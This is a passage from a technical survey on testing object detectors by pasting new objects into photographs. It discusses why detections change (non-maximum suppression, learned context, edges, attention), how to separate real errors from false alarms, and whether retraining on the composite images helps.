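The grey area also affected the results. When a search failed, the object's descriptor had typically become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds, and the most common wrong answer was "kite", one of the two COCO classes with the plainest backgrounds. This calls for caution about the cat probe, since a blank background may itself push the detector towards some label. Meivar and Avidan therefore also pasted objects into random real scenes, and accuracy fell for all ten networks. Inserting a new object changes far less of the other objects' surroundings than these tests did, so its effect should be smaller.

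### A chain reaction in non-maximum suppression

NMS can pass a change from one box to another. Suppose two people stand side by side, and the detector produces three candidate "person" boxes, each 100 pixels wide and all the same height. Box A fits the left person, box C fits the right person, and box B lies across both. The tester pastes a suitcase over the left edge of the left person, between pixels 0 and 25, where it affects only box A.

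| Box | Left and right edges | Original score | Score with suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 30, 130 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 60, 160 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A and B have an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, as do B and C, while A and C have an IoU of 0.25. In the original image, with an NMS threshold of 0.50, the detector keeps A, discards B and then keeps C, so it reports both people. In the composite image, B has the highest score, so the detector discards A and C and reports one person in a box that fits neither of them. At a matching threshold of 0.5, B can match one of the original detections, and the other counts as missed. The missed person can be the one on the right, even though the suitcase never touched them.

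The chain starts because the suitcase covers part of A, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe it as starting with a partly hidden object. If the inserted object isn't allowed to overlap other objects, it hides nothing, so something else, such as feature interference, has to change a score first. NMS can then enlarge a small change. If A originally scored 0.81 instead of 0.90, a drop of 0.02 would put B ahead.

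MetaOD pastes objects of classes already in the photograph, which can also change other detections because the new object's candidate boxes compete with those of its neighbours. A candidate box drawn around both the old and the new object can overlap the old object's box enough to eliminate it, even though the objects don't touch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chains could reach distant objects, but this is difficult because each step is short. Two boxes of equal size with an IoU above 0.5 can be offset by at most a third of their width. With boxes 90 pixels wide, a chain would need at least ten steps to cross 300 pixels. Each step would also need a candidate of the same class above the confidence threshold. This could happen in a dense crowd, but not across an empty floor. NMS should therefore cause violations mainly in groups of overlapping objects of one class.

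Nobody appears to have tested this by recording the candidates before and after an insertion. YOLO26 would be convenient for such a test because it has one output branch that needs NMS and one that doesn't. If the chain reaction matters, the branch with NMS should lose more objects in crowded groups. The two branches are also trained differently, so the comparison would be imperfect.

### Objects that usually appear together

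A wide receptive field gives the detector information about an object's surroundings, and training determines how the detector uses that information. If most remote controls in the training photographs lie near a television, the presence of a television can raise the score for "remote". In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Sarker and colleagues, 2022), several networks used only the rest of the scene to guess the class of an object hidden behind a black patch, and they did better than chance. These networks were not detectors, but the result confirms that scenes contain enough information for such guesses.

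*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) gives an example from DETR. The paper's method adds patches of a photograph step by step to find those that contribute most to a detection. For a surfboard, it selected the board and the surrounding sea. When it instead removed patches from the full photograph, it selected only the board. The sea evidently supported the detection, but the board mattered more.

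*ContextShift* tested learned context on a larger scale by sorting the replacement backgrounds according to how often an object's class occurs in that type of scene. The benchmark also records whether the detector still produced any candidate box for the object, regardless of its score:

| Background | Objects with a candidate box | Average score of remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| least typical fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
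| middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| most typical fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Unfamiliar surroundings mostly removed the candidate detection instead of lowering its score. If insertion works in the same way, lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. Performance also dropped in the most typical scenes, so familiar surroundings don't always help. *ContextShift* suggests that detectors have learned detailed patterns for such scenes, including lighting and scale, which a composite image may not match.

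Some detectors depend less on context. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, trained YOLOv9 to find harbour seals in drone photographs of an Alaskan glacier bay. They placed the seals from 44 photographs on 15 new backgrounds, including offices and deserts. Detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%), although the share was 31.8% on beaches. A detector for a single, distinctive class may not need to rely much on the scene.

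The same researchers also used an image generator to remove seals, which is nearly the reverse of pasting them in. Removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another, as expected from feature interference between neighbours. However, the generator may also have slightly altered the remaining seal, and the paper doesn't report how often the effect occurred.

Errors still occurred when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object within the same photograph, so new combinations of classes can't be the only cause. Learned context may still have contributed, because a copy has new neighbours. For example, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", which is the kind of mistake we would expect from a detector that relies on learned context. The researchers show four such photographs, and the cow's new label applies to the copy itself, which MetaOD would leave out of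 the comparison.

In 1,355 images, *ContextShift* moved objects to new positions within the same photograph and filled the holes they left. On average, the five detectors kept 94% of their average precision for the moved objects, so a new position alone did much less harm than most of the other changes tested.

If learned context is the main cause of violations, the detector should tend to falsely detect objects that usually accompany the pasted one, such as a computer mouse when a keyboard is pasted. Violations should also be rarer when the pasted object suits the scene.

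### Hard edges

Rosenfeld and colleagues also suspect that the abrupt outlines of pasted objects cause some violations. If so, these violations should occur close to the outline and disappear when the tester blends the edge into the background.

The available evidence suggests that edges play a minor role. When Meivar and Avidan softened the border between the object and the grey area, the networks kept only 1.2 percentage points more of their accuracy. *ContextShift* found the same pattern of missed objects with different blending methods. The hard-edged white and noisy squares of Saha and colleagues did not lower YOLOv2's accuracy, but they were in a corner, not right beside an object.

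None of these experiments checked the insertion relation both with and without blending. A tester could do so by adding a third version of each image, with a plain grey silhouette in place of the pasted object. If the detector misses the parked car beside the silhouette as well as beside the pasted dog, the cause is probably not specific to the dog.

### Attention in transformer detectors

A convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of an image. A transformer connects them in one step through self-attention. For each cell of the feature map, it calculates how relevant every other cell is, converts these values *s* into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of all cells' features:

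weight of cell *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Suppose a map has four cells, one of which contains a cup. If all four have a relevance of 0 for the cup's cell, each gets a weight of 0.25. The tester then pastes an object into the farthest cell, and that cell's relevance rises to 2. Its weight becomes 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the other three, including the cup's cell, drop to 0.10 each. The calculation doesn't use the distance between the objects. Real maps have hundreds of cells, and the network also receives information about their positions, so it can learn to favour nearby cells. But influence doesn't have to fade with distance as it does in a convolutional network.

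This description fits the original DETR. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) explains that Deformable DETR learns which locations to sample for its attention. A pasted object may therefore have less influence if it is not at one of those locations.

Without NMS, the chain reaction described above can't occur. But DETR's output slots share information, so a new bird could make the slot for an existing bird switch to "no object" if the network treats the two as duplicates. If this hypothesis is right, the detector would miss objects of the same class as the inserted one, even where the boxes don't overlap. Some users also add NMS to a transformer, which makes the chain reaction possible again. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran Grounding DINO with an NMS limit of 0.70.

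Attention does not seem to make a network much more dependent on context than convolution does. Meivar and Avidan found that a convolutional network kept 66% of its accuracy without the surroundings, while a comparable transformer kept 59%. For a smaller pair with the same training data and image size, the figures were 56% and 49%. Meivar and Avidan call attention and large receptive fields "two routes to the same leak". Their experiment did not test detectors, but *ContextShift* did, and it also found no clear division between transformers and other detectors.

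Both studies replaced the surroundings, and no published experiment has compared how transformer and convolutional detectors respond to an inserted object. An experiment could run both on the same image pairs and record the distance between each missed object and the inserted one. If attention is an important cause, the transformer should stop detecting objects far from the inserted one more often than the convolutional detector does.

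## Deciding whether a violation is a real detector error

A violation points to a detector error if the inserted object caused the change and the change made the output worse. But the output may have changed for reasons unrelated to the new object, or the detector may have dropped a box that was already wrong.

*Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) uses a small calculator program to show that a violated relation doesn't always indicate a bug. Under one relation, multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. This held for 99% of additions of random digits. The exceptions were additions of 0 and 0, where the calculator correctly returns 0 both times. The exceptions to the insertion relation are harder to list, but a tester can check for several of them.

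### Corrections that look like misses

In the earlier street photograph, the detector labelled a post box "person". If it stops doing so after the tester pastes a dog onto the road, MetaOD counts a missed person, although the output for the composite image is more accurate. If the detector finds the overlooked fourth pedestrian only in the composite image, MetaOD counts the new box as spurious.

Corrections can outnumber real losses even if most of the original detections are right. For example, this could happen if a detector reports 100 objects and an insertion removes 1% of the right detections and 5% of the wrong ones.

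| Original detections | Number | Share removed | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| wrong | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| all | 100 | 1.8% | 1.8 |

An average of 1.0 out of 1.8 lost detections was wrong, so 56% of the apparent misses are corrections.

The share of apparent misses that are really corrections depends on how much more likely wrong detections are to disappear than right ones. Suppose the detector starts with 80 right and 20 wrong detections. If both kinds are equally likely to disappear, only 20% of the apparent misses are corrections, and corrections become the majority once wrong detections are more than four times as likely to disappear. Such a difference is plausible because wrong detections often have low scores, but nobody appears to have measured it in an insertion test.

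Raising the confidence threshold is an easy remedy, though the test would then cover fewer objects. If 95% of the detections above the new threshold were right and the loss rates stayed the same, corrections would make up 21% of the apparent misses.

### Comparing lost detections with human labels

If the photograph comes from a labelled collection, the tester can use the labels to check whether each lost detection was correct. The labels of the existing objects remain valid because the inserted object doesn't cover them.

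But the labels are incomplete. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate COCO's 5,000 validation images, which raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from groups of objects that COCO's annotators had not labelled individually. Experts who reviewed a sample of 600 images found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

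A tester who relies on the original labels would therefore count some detections of real objects as wrong, and would count it as a correction when the detector loses one of them. Suppose that five of the 20 "wrong" detections in the hypothetical case are of real but unlabeled objects, and that the detector loses them at the same 5% rate. The expected number of corrections then falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and their share of the apparent misses falls from 56% to 42%.

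Most of the omitted objects are small or hard to identify. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators, the number of missing labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685. So COCO's labels are a reasonable guide for large objects, but a person should check a small lost detection before dismissing it as a correction.

Insertion tests can also help to find missing labels. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022) describes MetaIC, a tool that pastes objects into photographs and compares the captions a program writes before and after. If both captions mention an object that the human caption omits, the human caption is suspect. Similarly, if a detector keeps predicting an unlabelled box after dozens of insertions, the box may well contain a real object, though the detector could also be making the same mistake every time.

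### Scores that barely move

A car can also count as missed because its score fell just below the confidence threshold. This matters for a vehicle that brakes based on the detector's output, but it is weak evidence that the pasted dog in particular disturbs the detector, because almost any change to the image could have had the same effect.

To find such cases, the tester can run the detector again with a very low threshold, such as 0.05, and look up the score of the car it missed. A violation deserves attention if the score fell from 0.92 to 0.07, but belongs in a separate list if it fell by only 0.02. The cutoff should depend on how much the scores vary when the detector runs on the same image more than once.

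### Different answers for the same image

Repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In *Detectable by Design* (2026), two runs differed by less than 0.0003, which occasionally changed a decision in non-maximum suppression. This changed 0.1% of the selected points on average, and at most 2% for any one object.

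These were points on three-dimensional shapes, not boxes in photographs. If boxes behaved the same way, a photograph with ten detected objects would give a different result in about 1% of repeat runs. That variation would explain only a small part of the violations in MetaOD's main experiment, where 10.2% of insertions produced one.

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that detectors produced different final detections for the same image on a CPU and a GPU because candidate boxes reached non-maximum suppression in a different order. Sorting the boxes by score and position beforehand solved this. A tester with a downloaded detector should at least process the original and composite images on the same hardware with the same software.

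With a commercial service, the tester has no such control. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft between April 2018 and March 2019. They sent the largest set, COCO's 5,000 validation images, about every eight days. The responses changed over time, and the providers did not communicate this clearly. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) reports that some confidence scores shifted only slightly, as if from statistical noise, while others changed enough to cross the thresholds that developers normally set.

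Labels also became more general or more specific. If a service replaces "dog" with "border collie" between two requests, a comparison by class records a missed dog and a false detection of a border collie.

Sending the originals again, the precaution suggested earlier for commercial services, also provides a baseline, which is the share of originals whose two outputs differ. If this share is 2% and 10% of the composites show violations, roughly 8 percentage points remain to be explained. Establishing a low baseline takes many repeats, because even if 300 repeated images show no difference, the true rate could still be about 1%.

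Saving the file can also change the result. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that different programs for decoding or resizing a JPEG produce slightly different pixel values, and that a model's accuracy drops when its users decode images with a different program than its developers used in training. To test for this, the tester re-saves the original image with the same program and settings as the composite and runs the detector on the copy. If the detector misses the car in the copy too, the dog did not cause the miss. Using the copy as the original image throughout the test avoids the problem.

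### Paste edges

The plain grey silhouette from the previous section also works as a control for false alarms. If the detector misses the parked car beside the silhouette as well as beside the dog, the cause may be the hard edge or a sensitivity to any disturbance in that place.

A third image, with the dog's edges blended into the background, helps decide between these explanations. If the detector finds the car again in this image, the pasting probably caused the violation. A developer can give that violation low priority because cameras don't produce the unblended edges that pasting leaves. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* argues more broadly that a failure on an unrealistic image may not reflect a detector's ability.

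If the detector still misses the car when the edges are blended and also when the car is beside the grey patch, it has made an error that matters to a developer. The result with the patch shows that the dog's texture is unimportant, but a real street has plenty of plain grey objects, such as bins and electrical cabinets, and none of them should stop the detector from finding a parked car.

### Which controls to run

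| Control | What differs from the original image | A lost detection points to |
|---|---|---|
| send the original again | nothing | variation in the hardware or service |
| save the original again without editing | the file | compression, decoding or resizing |
| paste a textureless patch | an outline and a plain area | edges, or any disturbance in that place |
| send the failing composite again | the inserted object, as before | a repeatable effect |

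None of these controls can show whether the lost detection was right. That takes labels or a person.

The controls add relatively few runs to a test. Sending the original again and sending a re-saved copy take two more runs per photograph on each detector, however many composites the tester makes from that photograph. Only violations need the patch run and a second run of the composite. In MetaOD's main experiment, which had 500 photographs, eight detectors and 28,959 violations, the controls would have added about 66,000 runs to the original 282,820, an increase of 23%.

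The tester can search the results for conditions under which violations are unusually common. Duque-Torres and colleagues automate this search with association rule mining, which looks for properties of the input that tend to accompany a violation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 composites produce violations. For 150 of the composites, the original image had a detection just above the confidence threshold, and 60 of the violations come from this group. The group's violation rate is 40%, four times the overall rate of 10%, so the tester would examine the borderline scores before attributing the violations to the inserted objects. Duque-Torres and colleagues have tried the method only on their calculator, so its usefulness for images is unproven.

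### How far MetaOD checked its findings

Wang and Su sent about 800 of the failing images to the services again, inspected the results by hand, and found only lost and invented objects. They do not give a false-alarm rate.

Sending an image to the detector again can expose random variation, but not the other kinds of false alarm. A detector that gives the second car a score of 0.48 will probably do so again, and it will respond to the same hard edge in the same way. If the lost "person" was really a post box, the second run will confirm the loss without showing that it corrected an earlier mistake. A careful inspector would notice the post box, but Wang and Su don't say how many of the lost detections had been wrong.

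Recording a verdict for each of the 800 sampled images would have been enough for a useful estimate of the share of violations that are real detector errors. If the images were selected at random and 44% of them contained real errors, as in the hypothetical case, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. Without those verdicts, 38,345 images are known to break the relation, but the number that reveal a detector error is unknown.

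### False-alarm rates in related tests

The closest published figures come from MetaIC, which tests image captioning programs. Two researchers separately inspected every pair of captions it reported and discussed their disagreements. Depending on the captioning program and the amount of overlap allowed, 84.9% to 98.4% of the reported pairs contained a real error. For Microsoft's commercial service, the range was 96.1% to 97.4%. Summed over all six programs, 16,825 of the 18,161 reported pairs (92.6%) contained a real error.

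These numbers are encouraging, but they don't measure exactly what a detector tester needs to know. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* counts a report as a real error if either caption is wrong, so a correction also counts as a success. Only 120 of the 16,825 reports, or 0.7%, arose from an error in the original caption, so corrections were evidently much rarer in captioning than the 56% in the hypothetical case. They could be more common in detection, because a caption mentions only a few prominent objects, while a detector lists many doubtful ones. MetaIC also reports an error when the caption omits the inserted object, an omission MetaOD would ignore.

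Many of MetaIC's remaining false alarms came from vocabulary mismatches. A captioning program called an inserted bird a "parrot", which was correct but not on the tool's list of classes. Another caption changed "person" to "woman". A detector with COCO's 80 classes would not cause these problems, but a commercial service with a larger vocabulary could.

The choice of relation strongly affects how many reported violations are real errors. The same researchers also tested the captioning programs with blurred, sheared, or otherwise altered photographs, requiring the caption to stay the same. Only 12.9% to 41.2% of the reported violations contained real errors.

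Outside image analysis, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found real faults in 62% of 967 violations that three of its authors checked by hand. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. In an insertion test, the equivalent would be a composite in which the pasted object has damaged edges or hides something that the detector had not reported.

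"Precision" can also have a narrower meaning. For *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023), three graduate students checked whether pairs of captions really broke the relation. This measures how well the tool compares captions, but a pair can break the relation without containing an error that matters. Testers who report precision for an insertion test should say which definition they use.

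#### A comparison of metamorphic methods

In *An empirical study of fault detection effectiveness of metamorphic testing*, Qiu, Wang and Poon (2023) compared existing metamorphic methods for object detectors, which they divided into input-driven and output-driven methods. They applied the methods to different types of detectors and evaluated them with three measures of fault detection. The input-driven methods did better.

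This result is relevant to choosing a method, but it doesn't show how often a method raises false alarms. A tool that reported every pair of images as a violation would find every fault, but most of its reports could be useless. The result's implications for MetaOD are also unclear, since MetaOD edits the input but uses the detector's output to choose where to insert the object. To find out whether MetaOD's reports are reliable, someone still has to inspect a sample of them.

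### When a new object is legitimate evidence

The strictest version of the insertion relation makes the questionable assumption that a good detector should never use one object as evidence about another. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that surroundings can help a detector with small or partly hidden objects.

Suppose a photograph shows a blurred dark oval on a table. From its appearance alone, the probability that it is a remote control is 60%, and the probability that it is a computer mouse is 40%. In ordinary photographs, a keyboard is visible next to 5% of such remotes and 40% of such mice. If there is a keyboard next to the oval, Bayes' rule gives

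P(remote | keyboard) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.03/0.19 = 0.16

The probability of a mouse is therefore 0.84. With a confidence threshold of 0.50, the detector should report a remote when the keyboard is absent and a mouse when it is present. An insertion test would record one missed and one spurious detection, although the detector has used the evidence correctly.

The detector has no information about how the keyboard got into the picture, and it was trained on photographs of real rooms, where keyboards and mice often appear together. A tester could object that the pasted keyboard is not evidence, because a program put it there without regard to what the oval was, and that the probability of a remote should therefore stay at 60%. But a detector that ignored the association between keyboards and mice would pass more insertion tests and probably make more mistakes with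 small objects in real photographs.

*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) takes the opposite view. Its relations flag a model's conclusion as unreliable if it rests on features outside the object. This makes sense when a detector recognises a boat only because of the water around it. As a general rule, though, it would also reject the detector's reasonable conclusion about the oval.

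#### Clearly visible objects

The objection loses most of its force if the object is easy to see. Bayes' rule can also be written with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how common the new object is beside this kind of object / how common it is beside the alternative)

For the remote, the old odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the keyboard multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8. The new odds are 0.19, which gives the same 16% probability as before. Suppose instead that a parked car in plain view has a 99.9% probability of being a car, and that the new object is equally strong evidence against it. The odds fall from 999 to about 125, and the probability is still 99.2%. To bring it below 50%, the new object would have to be more than 999 times less common beside cars than beside whatever else the car might be, and a dog on the road is far from meeting that condition.

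The calculation works only if the probabilities are well founded, and a detector's confidence scores may not be. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian in full view a score of 0.88. Read as a probability, this score means odds of 7.3 to 1, and the same evidence would reduce the probability to 48%. The detector would then stop detecting the pedestrian. The arithmetic is correct, but the detector's initial doubt was unjustified because any person could see the pedestrian. Whether an object is "clearly visible" should therefore depend on what people can see.

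*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its requirements on the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the program's. The paper distinguishes two versions. Prediction-preservation requires the same output before and after the change. Like the insertion relation, it needs no labels. Correctness-preservation requires only that the program's performance, measured against human labels, does not get worse.

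An insertion can violate prediction-preservation without clearly making the detector less correct. In a hypothetical case with 100 detections, inserting an object removes some of them, which violates prediction-preservation. Precision rises slightly, from 80% to 80.7%, because the detector loses a larger share of its wrong detections than of its right ones, but recall falls by 1%. Whether the detector preserves correctness depends on how the tester weighs precision against recall.

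Hu and colleagues showed altered pictures of cars to about 2,000 participants to find out which changes people tolerate, then used the results to test 13 image classifiers. They covered eight kinds of change, including blur, frost and brightness, but not inserted objects, which their measure of visual change isn't designed for. A tester would need a separate experiment, which could show people a crop containing only the existing object and ask them what it is. If they agree, the detector should not need the rest of the scene either. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context, though it takes them longer.

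#### The relation that remains

The insertion relation can then be weakened to apply only to objects that people can identify from their own pixels and that the detector reports correctly in the original image. The detector must still report such an object correctly after the insertion of another object that doesn't cover it. It may report a blurred oval differently or stop reporting a post box as a person, but it violates the relation if it stops reporting a pedestrian in plain view.

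This relation covers missed detections. The corresponding requirement for spurious detections is that the detector must not report a new object where people clearly see none. A new box on the overlooked fourth pedestrian would be acceptable, but one on empty road would not.

People have already done much of the work for COCO's validation images. At least 11 people classified each object that Penquitt and colleagues annotated, so a tester could check only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class 80% of those people agreed on. They saw the objects in their surroundings, so their agreement is an imperfect substitute for judgments of the cropped pictures. For unlabelled photographs, the tester could use only large detections with high scores and have a person inspect the violations. Both restrictions exclude many small objects, which depended most on their surroundings in Meivar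 and Avidan's image-search experiment.

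## Retraining on the generated images

A developer can also retrain a detector on the composites that made it fail. This could reduce violations when the tester repeats the insertion test, and it could improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Either benefit can occur without the other, so an experiment has to measure both.

### MetaOD's experiment

Wang and Su trained an SSD MobileNet for 200,000 steps on 900 driving photographs from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD100K). MetaOD then produced 18,707 composite images on which this detector failed. Wang and Su continued the training for 10,000 steps in three ways and compared the results on 100 evaluation images.

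| Images used in the last 10,000 steps | Mean mAP (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 900 original images | 9.3 |
| 900 original images and 900 failing composites | 10.5 |
| 900 original images and 900 unselected composites | 8.6 |

Retraining on failing composites raised the score by 1.2 points, while retraining on unselected ones lowered it by 0.7. The drop suggests that the gain didn't come simply from having more images.

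But the differences are small for an evaluation set of 100 images, and Wang and Su report no repeated runs or error bars. Berkeley DeepDrive has ten classes, some of them rare. If the evaluation set contains only four buses, detecting one more can raise the AP for "bus" by up to 25 points. Averaged over ten classes, this raises the mAP by up to 2.5 points, twice the reported gain.

The detector was also very weak. Even if each training step used only one image, the detector had been trained on every photograph more than 220 times before the retraining began, so it had probably memorised much of the training set. Suitable new images could easily help such a detector, but they might help one trained on the whole collection less, or not at all.

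The choice of photographs might also explain the higher score. Failing composites come disproportionately from photographs in which the detector already had low confidence about some objects. Adding 900 of these composites trains the detector more on difficult scenes, which might have raised the score even without the inserted objects. Wang and Su could have tested this by adding unedited copies of the same photographs.

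They did not report the retrained detector's violation rate, so their experiment shows a possible gain in accuracy but not whether the detector became less sensitive to inserted objects.

### Why the inserted object needs a label

For the retraining, Wang and Su reused the labels of the original images, so the inserted objects had none. Training penalises a detector for confident boxes that match no label. Suppose MetaOD pastes a car onto an empty lane and the detector reports it with a score of 0.9. With a common form of the penalty, the logarithmic loss, the result depends on the label:

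- if the car has a label, the penalty is −ln(0.9) = 0.11
- if it has no label, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30

SSD's standard training method makes the problem worse. It discards most candidate boxes that contain only background and keeps those with the highest penalties, so a clearly recognised car without a label would be among the first it selects.

The detector may learn to ignore objects with hard edges, which would do little harm on real photographs. It may also become less confident about cars in general and miss real ones. Both sets of composites had this flaw, so it doesn't readily explain why the failing ones did better. It could explain why the unselected ones lowered the score.

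Missing labels could also distort a later insertion test, because MetaOD leaves the inserted object out of the comparison. A detector that had learned to ignore everything with a pasted edge might pass more often without being any better at detecting a parked car when a real van stops beside it.

### Copy-paste augmentation

Researchers were pasting objects into training images before MetaOD, and they normally labelled the pasted objects. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained Faster R-CNN to find particular grocery products, such as a certain brand of rice, in photographs of kitchens. A program cut the products out of existing pictures, pasted them onto indoor backgrounds, and generated the labels from where it had placed each product.

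| Training images | mAP on real kitchen photographs |
|---|---|
| about 6,000 composites | 76.2 |
| real photographs | 86.3 |
| both | 88.8 |

The composites were more useful when the detector had to work in a different set of rooms. Training on real photographs alone gave an mAP of 41.9 there, and adding composites raised it to 51.1.

Simple pasting gave worse results because the detector learned to recognise the edges instead of the products. With unblended edges and no distractor objects, mAP was 65.9. The researchers then made several versions of each scene, with the same objects in the same places but different blending. The edges varied while the labels stayed the same, so the detector could no longer rely on a particular kind of edge. This raised mAP to 73.7.

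Pasting in "distractors", products that the detector was not supposed to report, raised the score further, to 76.2. Distractors are correctly left unlabelled because they belong to none of the detector's classes, and they teach the detector that a pasted edge doesn't always mean a product it should report. MetaOD also leaves its inserted objects unlabelled, but this is an error for a car, which the detector should report.

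*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to COCO. Its program selects two training photographs, resizes and sometimes mirrors them, and pastes a random selection of objects from one into the other. It adds labels for the new objects, deletes the labels of objects they cover completely, and shrinks the boxes of those they cover partly. It never checks whether the scene makes sense, so a giraffe may appear next to a footballer. Across seven models, this raised box AP by 1.0 to 1.5 points, with an average of 1.3. The models already performed well without it, with box APs between 47.2 and 52.9.

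Ghiasi and colleagues found that blending made almost no difference, unlike in the kitchen study. This is probably because their training images contained many labelled objects that were already in the original images. In the kitchen composites, every labelled object was pasted, so a pasted edge was a much more reliable clue to a labelled object.

Cut-and-paste training has remained in use with newer detector designs. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) used it as a strong baseline for five detectors, including a transformer called DINO.

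Copy-paste augmentation also differs from failure-aware retraining in that it doesn't select images on which the detector failed. Its success shows that correctly labelled pasted objects can improve accuracy, but not that composites the detector fails on are better training material than others, or that the detector violates the insertion relation less often after training.

#### Photographs without labels

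A tester who uses MetaOD on unlabelled photographs has no original labels to reuse. Ghiasi and colleagues tried a possible substitute called self-training. They trained a model on labelled photographs and used it to label others. They then pasted labelled objects into both sets of photographs and trained a model on the resulting images. For one model with a box AP of 48.5, self-training and copy-paste each added 1.5 points, and using both added 2.9.

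The same approach could work after an insertion test, using the detections on the original image as labels for the existing objects. But these labels would include the detector's mistakes. If the detector detected a post box as a person in the original image but not after the insertion, retraining would teach it the mistake again. A human reviewer should therefore remove such false alarms from the labels before retraining.

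### Did retraining reduce the errors?

Three other groups retrained detectors on images with inserted or moved objects, but only one reran the test and counted the failures. That study, *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models* (Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, Kyushu University, 2023), found fewer failures in eight of ten retraining set-ups and more in the other two. *MultiTest* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured average precision on edited images instead.

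*ObjTest*'s labelled composites would be suitable for training, but its project page reports no retraining. Mütze and colleagues mention fine-tuning on their detectors' failures, but only as future work.

| Study | Images added for retraining | Main result | Did violations fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Su | 900 failing composites, inserted objects unlabelled | mAP on 100 evaluation images: 9.3 to 10.5 | not reported |
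| *MultiTest*, camera-only detector | 200 composites with rendered cars | AP on other composites: 60.2 to 94.9 | not reported |
| Lu and colleagues, YOLOv5 | traffic-light images with 12 kinds of edit, labels corrected | mAP on edited images: 41.6 to 60.8; on real images: slightly higher | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues (Kyushu) | new composites of photographs that had failed | failure rate: 14.2% to 10.3% at best | in 8 of 10 set-ups |

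#### Better scores on the same kind of image

The largest improvement in the table comes from MultiTest. Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 composites for each driving system, added 200 of them to the original training set and tested the retrained system on the other 800. They repeated the retraining five times and averaged the results.

After retraining, the camera-only detector scored an AP of 94.9 on composites, higher than the 90.2 it had scored on real KITTI photographs before retraining. KITTI is the driving dataset that supplied the backgrounds. The detector had evidently become very good at detecting rendered cars. MultiTest's AP includes the inserted cars, so much of the gain may come from detecting them rather than from still detecting the cars already in the photographs. Gao and colleagues don't report the retrained detector's accuracy on real images.

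The training and test composites may also have shared backgrounds. The main experiment used 200 scenes. If the 1,000 composites came from these scenes, five from each, and 200 were chosen at random for training, then about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) of the test composites would have a background that the detector had seen in retraining.

Searching for failures helped only a little in MultiTest's experiment. Retraining on composites with randomly placed rendered cars raised the camera-only detector's AP to 93.2, so the search added only 1.7 points to a gain of 33. In MetaOD's experiment, by contrast, retraining on selected failures improved the detector, while retraining without that selection made it worse.

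Gao and colleagues also retrained the systems on MetaOD's composites. The AP for boxes in the camera image fell by 8.1 points for one system, rose by 9.3 for another and barely changed for the remaining two. They suggest such images don't help because the camera and lidar data don't match. That can't explain the result for the camera-only detector, whose AP went from 60.2 to 60.0. A simpler explanation is that the test images contained MultiTest's rendered cars, which weren't in the MetaOD images used for retraining. The published results list only one "original" score for each system, which suggests all versions were tested on the same images.

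Lu and colleagues report accuracy on real images. Their program moves, adds, rotates, recolours or resizes traffic lights, and simulates weather and camera faults. They corrected the labels whenever an edit changed a light, then added a random 20% of the edited images to the training set. This was ordinary data augmentation, because they did not select images on which the detector had failed.

Retraining raised mAP on edited images by 67.5%, averaged over four detectors and two collections of photographs. On real images of traffic lights, mAP hardly changed. For the larger collection, YOLOv5's mAP on real images averaged 61.5 both before and after retraining with single types of edit, while Faster R-CNN's fell from 45.9 to 44.3.

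*TigAug* also includes examples in which the detector reports an altered traffic light correctly but misses an unaltered one, the kind of error that the insertion relation is designed to find. Lu and colleagues didn't count these errors separately, so the higher mAP doesn't show whether they became rarer.

Three graduate students judged 27.9% of the edited images unnatural. Removing these images from the training set made little difference to YOLOv5's accuracy on real images. A developer may therefore not need to discard every edited image that looks unnatural, though missing labels are a more serious flaw than an odd-looking traffic light.

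#### The study that counted failures again

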